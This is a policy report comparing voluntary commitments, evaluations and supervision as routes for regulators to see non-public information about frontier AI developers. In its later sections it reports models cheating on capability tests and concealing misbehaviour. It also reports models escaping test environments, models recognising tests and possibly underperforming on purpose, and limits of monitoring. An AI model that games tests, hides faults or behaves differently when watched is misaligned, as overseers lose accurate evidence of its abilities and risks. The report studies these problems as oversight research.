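# Regulator access to non-public information about frontier AI, compared with voluntary commitments and model evaluations

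## The question, the three approaches and the information at stake

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies also test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, and whether it could escape its operators' control. Governments have to judge on the public's behalf whether such risks are acceptable, but they mostly do so without the facts the developers have.

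In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies made the same complaint in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies held "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do, how well the safeguards worked and how serious the various risks were, but had only weak duties to share any of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) compared this with other industries. A chemical supplier in the EU must file safety and toxicological data for any substance it makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year, while governments had to rely on whatever information AI developers volunteered. Laws in California and the EU have since made some disclosure compulsory.

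Howell (2024) pointed out in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* that regulated firms always know more than their regulator, but that AI developers are themselves still learning what their models can do. Access to a company's files can narrow the gap between company and government, but it cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. An official with full access might find only that the developer does not know whether its model is dangerous, which would still be worth learning if the company's public statements sounded more confident.

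### Who and what the rules cover

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. This definition is hard to turn into a legal test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, because capability bears more directly on risk than computing power or money does. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, uses computing power instead. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (text archived in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is classed as "large" and has heavier duties.

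A developer can easily apply the 10^26 figure to its own training run, but an outsider cannot readily check the result. Outsiders therefore lack information about which developers the law covers, even before they ask whether a model is dangerous. The law requires a state department to review these definitions every year and to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

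Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or comparably large damage, and statutes set their own thresholds for it. SB 53's threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

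A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California requires large developers to publish and follow one, but each developer defines its own thresholds.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, often before or without public release. It matters because the public usually learns about a model when it is released. SB 53 requires its main public report when a developer makes a model available to third parties, so a model used only internally triggers no such report. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies.

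### What developers know and outsiders do not

The catalogue that Brundage and colleagues drew up of things a company could open to an outside examiner has more than thirty entries, from model weights to casual conversations with staff. These seem the most important for catastrophic risk:

- Unreleased models show what is coming before the public can use it. Developers may also hold "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. These show what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.
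- Full test results, with methods, sample sizes and transcripts, help show whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.
- Reasoning traces, the working text a model generates before its answer, help an examiner tell a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or underperforms.
- Logs show what a model did once it was running. Computing records also let an examiner compare the size of a training run with the size the company declared.
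- Incident records show what has already gone wrong. California's reporting duty covers stolen weights and loss of control only where someone dies or suffers injury, so a company's own records may hold a good deal more.
- Security measures show how hard it would be for a criminal or a foreign state to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.
- Training plans give warning of a new model months ahead.
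- Minutes, approval emails and records of escalated concerns can show who raised a worry, who overruled it and why.

Training plans are the least obvious entry on the list. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, notes that until recently a state would first hear of a powerful new model from a company blog post. He proposes that developers disclose, before they start training, the expected dates, the computing power, a description of the data and the capability they expect. If the data included biological sequences, for instance, governments would have reason to look harder at weapons risk. They could also check the figures against one another, because researchers have found regular relations ("scaling laws") between computing power, data and performance. A plan that combined enormous computing power with a modest capability forecast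 would raise questions. Belfield expects companies to resist publishing some of this, since competitors could use it to work out costs and release dates, and he suggests disclosing the most sensitive details only to governments.

Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time, for four reasons. First, developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house or give them only to selected customers. Second, they may publish less about risks and safeguards, because criminals could use the details. These two reasons apply even if every developer behaves well. Third, systems built from several interacting models will be harder to understand from their final output. Fourth, more capable models may produce deceptive outputs or perform badly on purpose.

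### Degrees of access to a model

An examiner with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access is full access to the model, which lets the examiner inspect its weights and its internal activity as it computes, and train it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes these terms from software testing, along with "grey-box" for partial access between the two. It adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as code, training data, documentation and the findings of internal tests.

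Even full white-box access does not include outside-the-box access, which includes documents about the developer's methods and data. Someone with only the weights cannot assess those methods or data, while having only the documents does not allow them to query the model.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets an examiner see only a model's inputs and outputs, leaves a lot hidden. Examiners can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and the same test still works after the developer changes the model's architecture. The two positions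 are compatible, since the first concerns what a rigorous examination needs and the second the least an examiner should accept.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose a scale on which evaluators get more access and information the more a model's capability has advanced. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. A significant jump in capability might call for grey-box access and substantial information, and a step-change for white-box access and comprehensive information. They treat time separately, because even an examiner with deep access can do little in a few days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of two Anthropic models, Claude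 Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had about a week.

A developer can give an examiner deeper access without handing over a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the examiner can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

### Three approaches

The case for giving governments visibility into frontier developers goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a July 2023 white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Some of them later wrote in Lawfare that the paper had introduced the term "frontier" for such models. The paper described three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to keep a released model from causing harm, and capabilities spread quickly to other actors.

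Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, visibility for regulators, and mechanisms to make developers comply. They listed four ways for a regulator to gain visibility: setting up a voluntary disclosure scheme, making disclosure compulsory, auditing companies directly or through third parties, and protecting whistleblowers. They called industry self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough. They reserved licensing, the strictest tool they considered, for the riskiest activities.

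The three approaches that policymakers have since considered rely on these blocks to different degrees. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law obliges the company to make or keep. The company sets the standard, and outsiders see what it chooses to publish. Such a promise can also cover access to information. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish. They added "as appropriate", which leaves the decision with the company.

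In an evaluation-based regime, decisions about a model depend mainly on model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well safeguards restrain it. The quality of these tests limits how well the regime can work, and a test that finds nothing dangerous is hard to interpret.

Supervision gives officials standing access to a company's internal information and discretion over when and how to intervene. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills takes the idea from banking and argues that it suits a field in which regulators are still learning. Private outside auditors are an intermediate arrangement. They can examine a model or a whole company against a standard, but they have no public powers.

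### Two choices that debate tends to merge

These approaches differ in whether companies take part voluntarily or are compelled to, and in whether the examiner looks at the model or at how the company manages risk. People often treat these two questions as one when they argue about the approaches.

On the second question, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, hold that statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Brundage and colleagues also favour looking at the whole company, because a sound test of one component can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the overall risk. But they would draw companies into audits largely through insurance, government purchasing and other incentives, so a preference for examining companies does not commit anyone to compulsion. Crossing the two questions gives four cells:

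| | Examines the model | Examines the company's management of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Pre-release test by agreement with the developer | Company pledge, such as a safety framework it publishes by choice |
| Compulsory | Pre-release test that a law requires | Formal demand for documents; standing supervision |

The pre-release test appears twice because the same test can rest on an agreement or on a law. Some of the other placements are approximate. A regulator can demand test results as well as meeting minutes, and supervisors who can read a company's risk assessments can usually ask about its models too. California's law belongs in the bottom right because large developers must publish a framework and follow it. However, a company that sets its own thresholds keeps some of the freedom it would have under a voluntary pledge. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill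 as taking "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

Separating the questions makes it easier to see what a piece of evidence supports. Proof that companies break their promises is a reason to move down the table, and a legal duty to test models would address that problem. Proof that tests miss important dangers is a reason to move right, which a company could in principle do voluntarily by opening its records to an auditor.

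The table doesn't show what officials can do with the information they get. The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would require developers to report their models before public release or face a fine, but it would impose no licensing or safety standards. Officials would need some other law to act on what they learned. A demand for documents has a different weakness, because someone has to know enough to ask for them. Under the arrangement Wills describes, supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings without first opening an investigation, and could delay a release if what they found was serious enough.

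## Voluntary safety commitments and how far they have been kept

No regulator enforces a voluntary commitment, so it depends on several other steps to work. The company has to turn its public promise into an internal policy that its engineers and managers follow, then publish enough about what it did for outsiders to judge. Journalists, researchers and officials have to check the record. Finally, a company that fell short has to suffer for it, through lost customers, angry staff or a government that decides to legislate after all. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, calls this last step an implicit threat and adds that it depends on attention from governments and the public.

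Each step depends on the one before. If a company adopts a good policy but publishes nothing about it, outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that did nothing. Most of the evidence so far concerns this middle step, where companies have to disclose what they have done.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) summarises the principles behind them as safety, security and trust. Under safety, companies would test their models for biological, cyber and other dangers, partly with outside experts, and would share information about risks with one another and with governments. Under security, they would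 protect model weights and reward outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. The other commitments covered public reporting, labels for AI-generated content, research on harms to society and work on problems such as climate change.

The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one, a much lower threshold for companies behind the frontier. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Nobody set up a way to monitor compliance, and breaking a commitment carried no penalty.

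In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the wording of the text, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got the point if the researchers found one of its own public documents showing that it had met the indicator. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and considered evidence only up to the end of 2024. Two people scored every item separately and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest, and attributed many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments.

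The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. The items closest to catastrophic risk and information sharing varied enormously:

| What the company had promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
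| Join or set up a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Take part in a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk listed | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Companies scored lowest overall on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but its company scores fit the lower figure.) Some of the zeros mean little, because the White House asked for the same promise from companies that mostly do not develop models.

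The promise to share information with governments bears most directly on the gap between what companies know and what officials know. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for this promise, because each had an agreement letting the US AI Safety Institute test its models. More companies have probably shared information, because a company that tells a government something in confidence leaves no public trace and, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, may not be free to reveal that it did so.

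The overall average could be too low for the same reason, but there are also reasons to think it is too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they make no models that generate them. All 16 got the point for an information-sharing forum by belonging to a government-run consortium, although the researchers found no evidence that members gave the government non-public information through it. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct worked against it.

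None of this shows whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against about 45% for the September group. The first group had a little more time, but Wang and colleagues suspect that its business practices fitted the commitments better. If careful companies are quicker to sign, a high score may reflect which companies signed more than any effect of signing. The researchers suggest that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can see which actions the companies would not have taken otherwise.

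Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check by MIT Technology Review that used a different method and found similar results. A reporter asked the first seven signatories what they had done in the year since signing, and six replied. She found more progress on testing and watermarking than on information sharing and public reporting.

Outside scrutiny of this kind can amount to writing to a press office. The Brennan Center (2025), a US law and policy institute, published emails that include a December 2024 request to Amazon for a statement on its AI commitments. Amazon had no duty to answer, but a communications manager wrote back that staff absences had delayed the answer and promised one by the following week.

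### Seoul and the company safety frameworks

The commitments that sixteen companies made at Seoul in 2024 were an improvement in one respect, because they gave each company a limit that others could see it exceed. Under the main terms, which Belfield quotes, companies would assess a model's risks throughout its life, including "as appropriate, before and during training", and would develop it further only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. They would also publish how they were doing this, unless that would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

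Under these terms, the company chooses the threshold, decides whether the model is below it, and decides which details are too sensitive to publish. An outsider could detect a breach only if the company published an assessment that contradicted its own decision.

Around the Paris summit of February 2025, Google DeepMind updated its safety framework, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 released theirs. Wildeford, who attended the summit, took these publications as a sign that the industry was serious about its commitments. It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, but checking whether the company follows it requires access to internal decisions, and the Seoul commitments gave nobody a right to that access.

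Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the most demanding commitment a safety framework can include, a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy centres on documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

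The condition about a lead removes much of the old pledge's value, because companies have the most reason to neglect safety when the race is close, and in a close race nobody has a significant lead. A decent argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may just give the lead to a less careful one, and the dangerous model gets built anyway. Either way, Anthropic could make the change by itself, whereas a company bound by a statute would have had to persuade a legislature first.

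### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had told federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 voluntary commitments.

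The text takes up a single page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company is to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
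- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The line about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed incidents in which models under test reached beyond their test environments.

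The Accord is not legally enforceable and has no procedure or penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, until the signatories agree on standards, largely decide what the auditor looks for.

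Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be specific, aimed at the right companies and open to public verification. The Accord does reasonably well at targeting the right companies, since most of its signatories train frontier models. It does badly on specificity and public verification, because it calls for "robust" controls without defining them and none of its four layers includes a report to the public or to the government.

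That last omission makes the Accord weaker than its predecessors on access to information, even though its external audit and board committee go beyond what companies promised in 2023. The earlier signatories promised public reports and some sharing with governments. Under the Accord, an auditor could find a serious fault and the board could decide to leave it uncorrected without any official learning of the fault or the decision.

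The administration has followed up to some extent. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists these dates, citing a White House statement. Each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee "will aim" to meet to review compliance.

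None of these deadlines had arrived by early December, so the companies had neither kept nor broken this part of the Accord. The order of the dates is a little odd, because the auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and the first board review may cover standards adopted that same week.

### Why silence does not give companies away

Economic theory gives a reason to expect more disclosure than this. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analyzed markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it. Buyers assume that a seller who says nothing has something to hide, so sellers with better goods disclose their quality, which makes buyers more suspicious of those who stay silent. If the AI market worked this way, the public would need no disclosure law, because companies would reveal their safety records to avoid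 suspicion.

Suppose five firms have safety levels from 1 to 5. Each firm knows its level and can prove it. Outsiders value a firm at its true level if it discloses, and at the average level of all the silent firms if it doesn't.

| Firms still silent | How outsiders value silence | Who gains by disclosing at no cost | Who gains by disclosing at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 | 5 |
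| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 | nobody |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 | nobody |
| 1 | 1 | nobody | nobody |

If disclosure has no cost, a silent firm is initially valued at 3, the average of all five, so firms 4 and 5 disclose. The average of the remaining three is 2, so firm 3 discloses too, and then firm 2. Firm 1 stays silent, but everyone can now infer that its value is 1.

Now suppose disclosure costs 1, in the same units. Firm 5 discloses because it ends up with 4, compared with 3 if it stays silent. Silence is then worth 2.5, so firm 4 also discloses and ends up with 3. The remaining three firms average 2. Firm 3 would also end up with 2 by disclosing, so it has no reason to disclose. Firms 1 to 3 stay silent, and outsiders can't tell them apart. The least safe firm benefits most, since outsiders value it at twice its true level. If disclosure costs 2, even firm 5 gains nothing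 by disclosing, and all five stay silent.

Disclosure burdens AI developers mainly by exposing information that others could use against them. Rivals could learn about a company's plans, and copyright holders might find evidence for a lawsuit in a description of the training data. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would also help someone trying to steal them. Disclosing to a government in confidence would avoid some of these risks, provided the government can keep the information secret. The paperwork is a smaller burden because, as Belfield notes, companies already hold most of the information, and writing it up would cost little compared with a training run.

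The model's assumptions that firms know their level and can prove it also fail. Most of what AI companies publish about safety is their own account, which outsiders can't check. Developers often don't know how safe their models are, and this problem may be getting worse. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, said that as models become more powerful "it's harder to conduct oversight of them". If outsiders think a silent company may not know how safe its model is, they have less reason to assume the worst.

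The disclosure model also holds only if the audience notices silence and rewards safety. People can't draw conclusions from a company's silence about an AI model they have never heard of, which is usually the case for models that a company uses only internally. Customers mostly pay for what a model can do, and many of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not customers. Consistent with this, all 16 companies in the 2025 study reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

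Eleven companies offered no public evidence that they secure their model weights. Some may have poor security, while others may protect their weights well but have decided that saying so was not worth the trouble. Scores based on public evidence can't distinguish between these groups, but an official able to inspect the companies' security arrangements could.

### What pledges are good for

Voluntary pledges are quicker to make than laws. Little more than two months after the signing, the Accord's signatories had agreed dates for its first steps, while Congress, according to AP, still had no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a federal AI law. Pledges are also easier to revise, which matters when nobody is sure which safeguards work. Wildeford cites environmental review in the United States as a warning about rules that are hard to revise, because full reviews sometimes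 take more than four years and have held up clean energy projects. Companies can also follow the same pledge in many countries without waiting for their legislatures to agree.

A pledge can also make a later law easier to introduce. Wildeford gives the example of early aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations and regulators later built on them. Similarly, AI companies wrote safety frameworks voluntarily before California required large developers to publish and follow one. Legislators had working examples, and companies could hardly claim that such frameworks were impossible.

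The legal argument for pledges is that they can help set the standard of care in negligence cases. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care often looks at what similar companies do. If most developers test for biological weapons risk, for example, a developer that skips the test is easier to sue if someone is hurt. So a pledge can have legal force that its signatories never gave it, and it may even count against a company that didn't sign. But if the leading developers all loosen their frameworks, a defendant can point to the looser practice as normal. A negligence claim also comes only after the harm, which is a serious limitation when the harm could be a pandemic.

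### Competitive pressure

All of this assumes that companies keep their pledges long enough to matter. If two developers have each promised to pause at a certain level of danger, each does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does. Continuing lets a developer gain ground if its rival pauses and avoid losing ground if its rival continues. This is true even if both would prefer that both stopped. Wildeford compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each act in their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

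Google's record fits this account. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, the company said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified but notes that companies face little immediate consequence for withdrawing from a pledge. Anthropic's new condition on pausing also makes a safety measure depend on what competitors do.

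Two cases can't establish how often this happens, but they suggest which promises are at risk. A company gives up little by publishing a framework or reporting a model's capabilities, and competition hardly threatens those promises. But a company that keeps a promise to delay a model can lose its lead. That promise would also matter most if a model turned out to be dangerous, so a good score across a long list of commitments may be weak evidence of how a company would behave then.

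This weakens some arguments for pledges more than others. A pledge can still be a useful draft for legislation even if companies keep it for only a year or two. The argument from reputation is weaker, because a company under pressure can withdraw openly and say that its rivals left it no choice. Custom also takes a long time to become law. Aviation had decades for this, and could learn from crashes that were terrible but limited. Wildeford doubts that AI will allow that much time or that its accidents will be as limited, and concludes that governments may have to step in earlier than they normally would, at the risk of writing worse rules.

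Companies could try to escape the dilemma by making commitments jointly, and the Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits against AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development, and warns that the meetings may raise similar concerns. A joint pledge also does not restrain developers that stay out of it. A law can bind every developer in its jurisdiction, and companies that slow down to comply do not need to agree among themselves to do so.

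## What a model evaluation can and cannot establish

A model evaluation measures how one version of a model performed on certain tasks under certain conditions. It lets outsiders gather some evidence themselves, whereas under voluntary commitments they depend on what a company publishes. But a government wants to know whether releasing the model could lead to a catastrophe, and inferring that from evaluation results takes several steps, each of which requires judgement.

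### From a threat to a release decision

In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the work in enough detail for readers to follow most of the steps.

An evaluation starts from a threat scenario, an account of who might cause harm and how, so a threat that nobody thinks of at this stage goes untested. In AISI's scenario, an attacker has already got into a company's network and leaves the rest of the attack to the model. A different scenario, such as a skilled hacker who asks the model for help only with the hardest steps, would have required a different test.

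Testers can't let a model attack a real company, so AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The simulation is easier to attack than many real networks because nobody defends it and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. AISI explicitly told the model to attack and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with a bigger budget could probably do better. Someone has to decide when the testers have tried hard enough, and a team with little time will stop early.

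Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Which score matters depends on how much the attacker can help the model. If the attacker has no skill, only completed attacks count, but if a human can step in when the model gets stuck, a model that averages 22 steps may be dangerous even if it never finishes alone.

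Someone has to compare a score with a threshold to turn it into a finding. AISI concluded, without using a pass mark, that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once someone had gained access, but said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones. A developer would still have to decide whether that crosses a threshold in its own safety framework, and the evidence often doesn't settle the question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

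A dangerous ability matters less if safeguards keep users from reaching it, so safeguards need their own tests. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and look for weaknesses. The Safety Report warns that the outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. A team that finds no weaknesses may have had too little time or access.

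Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, to whom and with what safeguards. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Another company could have seen the same result, three successes in ten attempts on an undefended network, and judged the risk acceptable. According to the Safety Report, there is no established mechanism for validating such a judgement before release.

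### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a tester gives a model the same dangerous task 100 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

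A model that failed all 100 trials could still succeed almost 3% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the same figure.

| Trials, all failures | Highest true success rate still plausible (95%) | Chance of this clean result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 37% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | below 0.01% |

If each attempt to misuse a model has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^300). Yet a test of the same model with 100 trials would have about a 37% chance of recording no successes, and so of missing this risk.

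Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Testers can run that many with short questions, but hardly with simulated attacks that use up to 100 million tokens each. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble what an attacker would do. If a tester repeats one badly chosen prompt 30,000 times, the upper limit applies only to that prompt.

Successes are easier to interpret. Three completed attacks in ten attempts prove that the model can complete the attack in that setting, although its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Small samples are a bigger problem when testers compare models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the older version. If the two versions were equally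 good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more by chance about 18% of the time. AISI had further evidence of an improvement from a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the older version could not complete and the newer version completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

### When a model cheats

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. This mattered a great deal in June 2026, when METR (2026), a research non-profit, was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's ability by its "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

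METR calls it cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
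|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because METR discarded the cheating attempts, which left it with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

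None of the three treatments is obviously right. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats exploiting a bug in the test as skill at the task. METR considered none of the numbers robust.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but much of the evidence for it came from the company whose model METR was testing.

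An earlier evaluation produced a more usable measurement, but its conclusion also depended on information about how the model was built. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model low-risk partly because OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture or training incentives, which a tester can't determine from a score.

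METR found the misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour in internal use, and OpenAI had told METR about the incidents. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But if a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide them. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because checking requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

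### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better in the test or do worse on purpose, and either would undermine the result. Researchers measure this ability by showing models transcripts and asking which come from tests. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

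In 2025 Needham and colleagues tested whether nine frontier models could tell test transcripts from real use, using 1,000 transcripts. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model worked as an agent, taking actions over many steps. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 413 transcripts from more recent tests and 333 from real use. Its 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The exact rankings are less reliable, because which model produced the real-use transcripts explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed.

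A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, but some models do. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later.

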